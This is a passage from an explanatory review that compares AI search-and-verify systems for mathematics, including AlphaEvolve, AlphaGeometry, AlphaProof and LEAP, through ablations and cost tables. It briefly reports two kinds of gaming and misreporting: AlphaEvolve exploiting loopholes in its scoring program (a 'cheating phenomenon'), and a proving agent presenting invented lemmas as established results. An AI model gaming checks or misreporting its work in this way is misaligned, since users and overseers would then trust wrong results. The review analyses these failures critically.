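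The formula also applies to FunSearch if each run counts as one attempt. Four of the 140 runs found the 512-point set, so the estimate of p is about 2.9%. A team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding the set.

Each prompt contains earlier programs, so samples within a run are not independent. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a solution needs three improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each one in a given attempt. The chance of finding all three in a single attempt is one in a million. If the scoring program rewards each improvement separately, the search can keep each one and look for the next, so it needs about 300 attempts on average.

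The advantage disappears if partial progress does not raise the score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving to be outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Now suppose that the verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a share f of wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a share p are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

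p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.0001 and f = 0.001, about 9% of accepted answers are right. In 10,000 attempts, the verifier would accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, even though it rejects 99.9% of wrong answers. More attempts do not improve the ratio, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept at most about one in every 90,000 wrong answers.

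A second check can help a lot. If it also passes one wrong answer in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, then 99% of the answers that pass both are right. The second check adds nothing if it has the same flaw as the first.

An evolutionary search can amplify the effect of a flaw in its scoring program. A program that exploits a loophole gets a high score, so the search puts it back in the prompt and the model imitates it. Georgiev and colleagues observed this with AlphaEvolve and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes arose because the scoring program tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. If a function must never be negative, for example, the search can find one that is positive at those points and negative between them.

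Luck can have a similar effect when the scores are noisy. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied systems that design scaffolds, which are sequences of calls to a language model. Each system chose the scaffold that scored best on a small set of mathematics competition questions. On the following year's questions, the accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10%. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, which needs no search, lost only about 5% and did better than all of them.

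The new questions were probably harder, but the search had also partly selected lucky results. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen scaffolds ten times each on the original questions, their accuracy was lower than first reported. Testing the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing led to a better one, about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

For important uses, developers can combine a quick check during the search with a stricter one at the end. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up code that computes attention in language models. During the search, they compared each version's output with the original code's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

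Mathematicians need a stricter check than a scoring program when they want a result that covers infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers, but the scoring program could test only some of them. For one construction in three dimensions, Google's Deep Think wrote a general proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

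### Who deserves the credit

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on planning, argues that the guarantee of correctness in such hybrids comes from the verifier. A language model produces plausible answers, but nothing in that process ensures that they are right. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so every answer it accepts is right, whichever model proposed it. In the formula for accepted answers, this is the case where f is 0, and it holds however small p is.

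One reply is that proposing useful candidates is itself an ability. A perfect verifier paired with a model that never proposes a right answer will accept nothing. The cap set problem in eight dimensions has around 3^1,600 possible candidates, according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, so checking them all is infeasible. Older evolutionary systems needed people to write rules for changing programs, often separately for each problem. Codey had learned common patterns from a large amount of human-written code and could suggest sensible changes without such rules.

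Both points are sound, because the verifier determines whether people can trust an accepted answer, while the model largely determines how many attempts it takes to get one. A discovery by FunSearch is therefore evidence that its model's p was above zero with that skeleton and those prompts, but not that the model would be reliable without the verifier.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the language model in FunSearch used little context about the problem and served mainly as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The choice of model made little difference to their results, provided that it had been trained on enough code. FunSearch's success therefore provides little evidence about what distinguishes one language model from another.

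### Weaker models and simpler searches

The choice of model matters more in AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Using only a small model made the matrix results worse. Removing evolution, so that the model received the same starting program every time instead of the best programs so far, made results worse on both tasks. The researchers averaged only three runs of each version.

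Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and beating the published record cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model could not find the most elaborate constructions. More attempts can make up for a weaker model only if that model has a realistic chance of success.

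*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind and reports a similar pattern on a circle-packing problem. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's published result with the standard budget. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B beat it only after 50 extra rounds of search.

These experiments do not show whether an elaborate evolutionary search is worth its complexity. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods:

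- Independent sampling asks the model for many programs and keeps the best, as in the pass@k calculation.
- Sequential sampling also shows the model some of its earlier programs. It picks them at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

Each method used Gemini 2.5 models on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows five of the problems. AlphaEvolve's figures come from its own paper, and AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance.

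| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
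| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences mean little. The simple methods also did well on other kinds of task. For instance, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems.

These results may not contradict Novikov and colleagues' finding that evolution helps, because the two teams mostly tested different problems. The nine problems included the kissing number but not matrix multiplication. On the kissing number, both simple methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve. Evolution alone cannot explain that gap, because ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution and did even worse. AlphaEvolve's budget, its prompts and the way its team set up the problem may all have contributed. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets, citing later work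 on formal proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve when experiments cost hundreds of dollars each.

### What people put into the system

The way people set up a problem can matter more than the search. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible upper bound for an inequality from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. With the new version, ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all reached 0.3482 for the same $20, a further drop almost 20 times as large as the first.

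Advice in the prompt also has a large effect on results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and making those near the centre larger. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Comparing two search systems that use different prompts can therefore give one of them credit for knowledge its users supplied.

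Georgiev and colleagues saw the same effect when they looked for small Nikodym sets, another kind of point set. In a grid of q by q points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. They did not explain how to build such a set, but AlphaEvolve eventually found several. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

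Reports differ widely on how much work people have to do. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Mathematicians had already stated most of Georgiev and colleagues' problems precisely, with a quantity to maximise or minimise. The subject experts had to work out, partly from AlphaEvolve's failed attempts, what the scoring program should measure.

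## AlphaGeometry: which part of the system solved the problems

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the answers and a program scores them. In AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry, a conventional program writes most of each proof, and a small language model only suggests points to add to the diagram. In January 2024, AlphaGeometry came close to the average gold medallist on a set of olympiad problems. Other researchers later reached similar scores without a language model, although AlphaGeometry's result had looked like a success for its language model.

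### How the engine and the language model take turns

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe the conventional program, a symbolic engine that derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules. One part of it applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. For example, suppose it has two equations about four distances:

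a − b = b − c

d − c = a − d

The first means that a + c = 2b and the second that a + c = 2d, so b = d. The two parts take turns until neither produces anything new. If the statement to be proved is among the results, the engine traces back the steps that led to it and prints them as a proof.

The engine can reason only about points already in the diagram, and many proofs need others. A simple example is the theorem that if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, its angles at B and C are equal:

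1. The engine derives what it can from AB = AC but does not reach the goal.
2. The language model receives the problem as a line of symbols and proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. BD = DC because D is the midpoint, AB = AC by assumption, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The triangles therefore have equal sides and equal angles.
4. The angles at B and C match, which completes the proof.

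Harder problems may need several extra points, so the loop can repeat up to 16 times. At each step, AlphaGeometry keeps up to 512 promising sequences of constructions and samples 32 continuations of each.

The language model has 151 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of chat models, and a vocabulary of 757 entries. It learned without human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the points it depended on. Some proofs used points that were not needed to state the conclusion, and the model learned to supply such points. About 9 million of the 100 million training proofs contained such a point, and a second stage of training used only those proofs.

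### Removing the model and replacing it

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems in its main test. The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and people had translated them into the engine's language. Gold medallists averaged 25.9 and silver medallists 22.9, if partial marks count as fractions of a problem. Trinh and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed or replaced.

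| System | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with added points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the second stage of training | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The language model helped the system solve 11 more problems than it did with no source of new points, but only 7 more than it did with the hand-written rules. Removing a component shows how much the system needs something in that role. To test whether that component must be a neural network, researchers have to replace it with the best alternative they can find, because a weak one will make the network look more important than it is.

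Trinh and colleagues gave the hand-written rules a serious trial, running them on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. But the rules were 18 fixed patterns from older software. One applies when segments OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and extends AO beyond O by its own length.

The engine itself was also partly new. Its geometric rules alone solved 7 problems, and the algebra that Trinh and colleagues added raised this to 14. A substantial part of AlphaGeometry's progress therefore did not come from neural networks.

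### Older algebra on a laptop

Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points and checks whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems with a limit of 48 hours per problem. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 15, even though the team could not translate four of the problems for their software. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each and the fifteenth in three minutes. Both teams used the same geometry program, so the difference may come from how they translated the problems.

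Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. Together they solved 21 of the 30 problems on the laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. AlphaGeometry had used four graphics processors per problem and a pool of 10,000 ordinary processors shared by all the problems.

AlphaGeometry solved 15 more problems than the best previous method, but only 4 more than this baseline, which has no neural network. The baseline's 21 was still below AlphaGeometry's 25 and the silver medallists' average, so it did not show that the language model was unnecessary. Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed, so the two methods together solved 27.

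### Random points

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed a stronger challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their system, HAGeo, has no neural network. It calculates the coordinates of every point in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It adds some of these points to the diagram in up to six rounds and runs the engine. If that fails, it starts again with a different selection.

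HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems in a total of 1.5 hours on a 64-core machine, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. A version that chose the extra points at random solved 25. As with FunSearch, thousands of checked attempts can make up for a low success rate.

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of the first problem of the 2020 IMO. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with solving 24 problems, one fewer than the random-point method solved. An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand.

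The random version is still not a clean ablation of AlphaGeometry, because Duan and colleagues also built a new engine. The new engine took 1.75 seconds on average to process a problem, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's, and could handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's could not.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) explains why identical points matter. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to add a point X′ where line a meets the circle, and then prove that X′ lies on b. Both points are then on both lines, so they are the same point, and X is on the circle.

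This ability is useful only if something adds X′. The two engines therefore solve almost the same number of problems when they run alone, 14 and 15, but one may benefit much more from extra points. The values of a good engine and a good source of points depend on each other, so researchers cannot measure them separately and add them up.

The number of engine runs probably does not explain the random version's success. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when Trinh and colleagues cut the number of sequences it kept from 512 to 8. That allows at most 8 × 32 × 16 = 4,096 engine runs per problem, the same as the limit for random points. AlphaGeometry's model normally adds one point per run, while HAGeo can add several. This difference or the handling of identical points could have helped the random version.

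The next table arranges the published results on the same 30 problems by engine and by source of points. It includes AlphaGeometry2, DeepMind's successor system.

| Source of new points | AlphaGeometry's engine | HAGeo's engine | AlphaGeometry2's engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Random choice | Not reported | 25 | Not reported |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 28 | Not reported |
| Trained language models | 25, or 24 after the correction | Not reported | 30 |

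The two sets of hand-written rules differ, as do the computing budgets. Comparing random points with a trained model in the same column would settle the dispute, but no column contains both.

### Unnecessary does not mean useless

The evidence suggests that this benchmark didn't require a neural network. HAGeo, which doesn't use one, solved more of the problems than AlphaGeometry with far less computing. It also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 IMOs in under 20 seconds each. AlphaGeometry's 25 solved problems therefore don't prove that olympiad geometry requires learned intuition.

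The language model did contribute to the result. Adding its suggestions to AlphaGeometry's own engine raised the number of problems solved from 14 to 25 out of 30, while adding GPT-4's suggestions raised it only to 15. With the same engine, the model solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of its data and 25 when trained on all of it. This suggests that the choice of extra points mattered, since better training should not have helped if any points would have worked equally well. Differences of a few problems could be partly luck, but the increase from 14 to 25 is too large to dismiss.

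The evidence that machines can solve olympiad geometry problems is stronger now than it was in 2024, because several kinds of program can solve them, but the evidence that a neural network raised machines to medal level is weaker. AlphaGeometry was never strong evidence about chat models, because its language model learned only a formal geometry language and relied on a symbolic engine for deduction.

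### Harder problems

Duan and colleagues argue that the 30 problems are too easy and too few to compare good systems. They collected 409 olympiad problems that people had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the original 30.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
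| 4 and above | 136 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

AlphaGeometry kept only 16 sequences in this test, instead of 512, so that it could finish in the time allowed on the same 64-core machine. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to what the full system could do. The comparison between random points and HAGeo, which chooses points by hand-written rules, is much fairer because both used the same engine and 2,048 attempts. HAGeo solved more than twice as many problems in the hardest group as random points did, which shows that a good choice of points matters more as problems get harder.

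The argument for a learned model is that random search becomes hopeless when a proof needs many extra points. If there are 200 possible points at each step and only one useful sequence, a proof that needs one point takes about 200 attempts, while a proof that needs three takes about 8 million. *GenesisGeo* (2025) makes this point about non-neural search in general. Real problems are easier because several different points may work, but the number of possibilities still grows quickly.

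AlphaGeometry2 gives this argument some support. It solved 42 of 50 problems that cover all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, while the first AlphaGeometry solved 27 and gold medallists averaged 40.9. Its engine alone solved 16. The full system also solved 20 of 30 problems from among the hardest that experts had proposed for the IMO but that never appeared there. For one of these, it added 13 points to the diagram, whereas earlier solutions had relied on calculation or proof by contradiction, as far as Chervonyi and colleagues know. At the 2024 IMO, it solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds, as part of a joint entry with AlphaProof that finished one point below gold, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

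However, Chervonyi and colleagues changed nearly every part of the system at once. They extended the formal language to express 88% of IMO geometry problems instead of 66%, and they made the engine more than 300 times faster. They also replaced the small language model with several larger ones based on Gemini and let parallel searches share the facts they had proved. Their comparisons don't include the new engine with random or hand-written points. HAGeo's team did not report results on the hardest proposed problems.

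With only its most likely suggestion for each problem, an AlphaGeometry2 language model solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed extra points. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved 9. Solving about a third of these problems in so few attempts suggests that the model's suggestions are much better than chance, although only a test of 32 random attempts could confirm this. A model trained for only 250 steps solved 27 of the 50 problems when combined with the engine and a full search. Many olympiad problems may therefore need only rough guidance, which fits the success of random points.

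A Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters that had already been trained on mathematical text did no better, after the same geometry training, than a model of that size trained from scratch. However, the two models suggested slightly different points to add to the diagram, so using both improved the overall system.

The models also could not write a complete proof of any of the IMO problems without the engine, although most of the individual steps they wrote were valid or at least true. Chervonyi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that language models could eventually manage without such tools. That is possible, but a proof fails if even one necessary step is wrong or missing.

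### Larger models and what a fair ablation would hold fixed

*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, a system that gives a language model a larger role. The model has 32 billion parameters and reasons in ordinary language. It can propose new points, as well as intermediate claims for the engine to prove, and it receives the engine's response before its next move. InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, with up to 256 attempts at each and 200 moves per attempt. It did much worse when the model could propose only points.

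InternGeometry trained on 13,000 geometry examples, compared with about 300 million for AlphaGeometry2, but it started from a model that had already learned how to reason by training on other data. Its engine may also have helped it solve two problems that AlphaGeometry2 did not solve. Chervonyi and colleagues had attributed those two failures to advanced techniques that AlphaGeometry2's engine lacked, and Zhao and colleagues built InternGeometry's engine with a richer library of theorems.

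Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of training in *Euclid-Omni*. They removed the extra points from synthetic problems and trained a language model to restore them. Working with a symbolic engine, the trained model consistently beat commercial general models on olympiad problems. This supports the view that specialised training helps a language model, but points chosen at random or by hand-written rules might do as well.

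A fair ablation would keep the engine, the translated problems and the number of points per attempt the same, and vary only the source of the points: random choice, HAGeo's rules, a general model or a specially trained one. Researchers would need to run the comparison once with equal numbers of engine runs and once with equal total compute, because suggesting points with a language model takes far more compute than choosing them at random. They should also report results for several amounts of search and levels of difficulty. If random points trailed the trained model at 32 attempts but caught up at 4,000, the model would mainly save engine time. If they never caught up on the hardest problems with any practical amount of search, the model would be solving problems that random search could not.

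## AlphaProof and the general models that later matched it

AlphaGeometry 2 handles only plane geometry. When Google DeepMind attempted the 2024 IMO, it relied on a second system, AlphaProof, for the problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. DeepMind had trained AlphaProof only to find proofs in the formal language Lean. By 2026, general models working with Lean were solving similar and harder problems, often for less than ten dollars each.

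### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, which either settle a goal or replace it with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The induction tactic replaces it with two goals. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, and the second is 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1, with 0 + n = n as an assumption. Lean checks each step, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

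Proving a theorem is therefore a little like playing a game in which the remaining goals are the position and the tactics are the moves. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning method. AlphaProof searches through possible proof steps and trains the language model on each proof that Lean accepts, so the model can then attempt harder problems.

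A chess program can keep practising from the same starting position, but a theorem prover needs a large supply of different theorems, and people have written relatively little mathematics in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of translations in the millions. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. Translation errors probably did little harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise on.

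For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated millions of variants of each problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. One answer from AlphaProof could involve an entire training run, so it is hard to compare with one answer from a chat model.

### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They earned full marks on four of the six problems, each worth seven points. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Gold medals started at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

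The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand for the systems. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and in its acknowledgements Google DeepMind credits separate informal systems with working out final answers.

None of this makes the proofs less valid, and two prominent mathematicians marked them by the IMO's rules. The result was strong evidence that a learned system could find difficult proofs outside geometry, but much weaker evidence about chat models, which had neither AlphaProof's training nor its search.

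### The argument that hybrids deserve the credit

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, took the result as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he argues that language models "can't sanity-check their own work" and will never be reliable on their own. He considers them useful only as components of larger systems, and believes general intelligence cannot be reached without a symbolic part. He also called the hand translation "a kind of cheat", because people still had to understand the question.

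The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge went further and claimed that the part of AlphaProof that is not a language model "is the one that solves the math". This description fits AlphaGeometry better, since its symbolic engine writes most of each proof. In AlphaProof, Lean checks whether each step is valid, but a neural network that began as a language model suggests which steps to try.

Marcus's own claim was soon tested directly. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a general model had reached gold-medal level at that year's IMO by writing proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Huang and Yang also reported a gold-level result, using a procedure that repeatedly verifies and refines a proof and works with different language models. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and Yang's work among the evidence that general models have become strong at informal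 mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot check their own work at all.

But the results don't show that such checks are reliable. People still had to mark the proofs, and *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how subtle errors make expert review of informal proofs expensive. The researchers found that, on some research problems, their own agent relied on invented lemmas that it described as established results. Lean had not accepted these lemmas as proved, so the agent could not present a proof that relied on them as finished.

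Marcus was therefore right that an independent checker adds something a language model's own judgement doesn't. To test whether the rest of AlphaProof, including its specialised training and search, was equally important, researchers can keep Lean and replace everything else.

### A general model in place of the specialised prover

Kung and colleagues did this with LEAP, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and no model trained specially for Lean. They first asked Gemini to write complete Lean proofs for the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a North American undergraduate mathematics contest where the median human score was 2 out of 120. Gemini solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. In LEAP, the same model solved all 12 within two runs.

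LEAP works on one goal at a time:

1. Gemini writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to Lean's error messages.
2. If this fails, Gemini plans a set of lemmas, which are smaller statements from which the goal would follow.
3. Gemini writes a Lean sketch that proves the goal from the lemmas and leaves the lemmas themselves unproved. Lean checks that the goal really does follow.
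4. A further call to a language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal. If they pass, LEAP stores them in a shared graph and works on each in turn.

The graph lets LEAP prove a lemma once and use it in several places. The graph also keeps alternative plans for the same goal, so LEAP can switch to another when one fails.

Kung and colleagues also built Lean-IMO-Bench, which consists of 60 olympiad-style problems, half in a Basic set and half in a harder Advanced set. Lean experts wrote and checked the formal statements by hand.

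| System | Basic | Advanced | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | 10.0% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% | 12% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% | 33% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% | 48% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% | 60% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 70% |

Aristotle has specialised proving components and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. Numina-Lean-Agent gives a general coding agent tools for working in Lean. It beat Aristotle overall, but only with Claude. LEAP also beat Aristotle overall.

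The 5% is a poor measure of specialised provers in general because it comes from a single open model with 32 billion parameters. Kung and colleagues did not test AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that another trained prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems. LEAP is good evidence that a large general model in a loop can beat a small specialised model without one, but it does not show how the best specialised provers would compare.

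A separate experiment shows why the loop suits a general model. Kung and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each problem in the Basic set, then up to 20 revisions based on Lean's error messages. Gemini solved 36.6% of the problems this way, up from 20.0% with 128 independent attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 6.6%, down from 10.0%, a difference of one problem. Its training had prepared it to write proofs, but apparently not to diagnose and repair them over many steps.

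Gemini seems to have struggled mainly with writing valid Lean, rather than with thinking of an argument. Even when the researchers gave it a correct informal proof to translate, it solved only 20.0% of the Basic problems and 3.3% of the Advanced ones. A test that asks for a finished Lean proof in one go therefore greatly understates how much mathematics a general model can do. Asking a chat model for a protein's coordinates in one go has a similar problem, but with Lean proofs a better procedure did recover the missing performance.

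### AlphaProof as an optional tool

LEAP contains no specialised prover, so it cannot show whether adding one would help. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested this directly with AlphaProof Nexus, a set of agents built at Google DeepMind. In the basic agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently on a Lean proof and revise it when Lean reports an error. The full agent adds two things:

- The copies can call AlphaProof to prove or disprove individual subgoals. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the agent stores AlphaProof's verdicts where every copy can use them.
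- An evolutionary search, modelled on AlphaEvolve, keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs and selects promising ones to develop further.

FunSearch's developers had left out theorem proving because they saw no clear way to score a partly correct proof. AlphaProof Nexus uses a cheaper Gemini model to compare unfinished proofs with each other for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess, which are used only to guide the search. Lean still checks whether a proof is finished.

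The researchers ran the full agent on 353 formal statements of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic agent, without AlphaProof or evolution, also solved all nine. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. Among the systems they tried, only those with a strong general model solved the problems, and they did not need AlphaProof.

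The researchers chose these nine problems because the full agent had solved them, so the comparison can't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. AlphaProof also ran only as a tree search, apparently without the additional training on problem variants that it had used for the hardest IMO problems. Its score of zero may therefore understate what the complete 2024 system could do.

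AlphaProof and the evolutionary search saved money on some problems. The simpler agents cost two to five times as much as the full agent on Erdős 138 and Erdős 125, two of the six problems that the paper's main comparison describes in detail. On the other four, the full agent was about half as cost-efficient as the simpler agents. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the full design because, when they planned the project, simpler agents performed poorly on contest problems. They attribute the basic agent's later success partly to better language models, and expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink.

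### A simple loop at lower cost

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked whether elaborate proving systems were worth their complexity. Their system, h1, gives a general model a Lean file containing the theorem and lets it edit the file in small steps. Lean checks every edit and returns any errors and remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and test fragments of a proof.

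When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it. If the proof fails, another call to a language model summarises what the attempt established and what went wrong, and the proving model continues from the same file with that summary. This repeats until a proof passes or the money runs out. One successful run used 1,123 of these summaries.

h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO with GPT-5.6 Sol, for an average of $8.33 each. The six runs took less than five hours in total, whereas AlphaProof had needed up to three days for a single problem in 2024. The comparison is loose because the problems differ from year to year. Like AlphaProof in 2024, h1 received problem statements that someone else had translated into Lean. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol before the contest, so the solutions could not have been in its training data.

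AlphaProof and h1 can be compared more directly on a random sample of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already solved informally. AlphaProof's published score is 50. In h1, the inexpensive open model DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the same score with an estimated limit of less than $0.30 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. Some of the mathematicians' solutions may have been in the models' training data, and Moalla and colleagues could not measure how much that helped.

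They also compared h1 with planned workflows, in which people decide in advance how the system should divide up a proof. Both systems in each row of the table use the same main model, although Moalla and colleagues inferred which model DeepMind's prover agent uses.

| Test and model | Other system | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 contest problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
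| 100 solved conjectures, Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepMind's prover agent: 66 solved, $100 limit | 66 solved, $25 limit |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 76% of attempts, $317 per success | 82.5% of attempts, $121 per success |
| FormalQualBench, 23 graduate-level theorems, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118 per success | 9 solved, $44 per success |

The first row supports h1 less strongly than it may appear. A difference of one problem in 672 is negligible, and the DeepSeek costs for h1 are estimates, because the team ran the model on its own computers. Goedel-Architect's first attempt, without help from informal proofs, solved 75.6% of the problems for $0.44 each, almost exactly what h1 achieved for $0.46. The large saving appears only when each system spends more to solve the harder problems.

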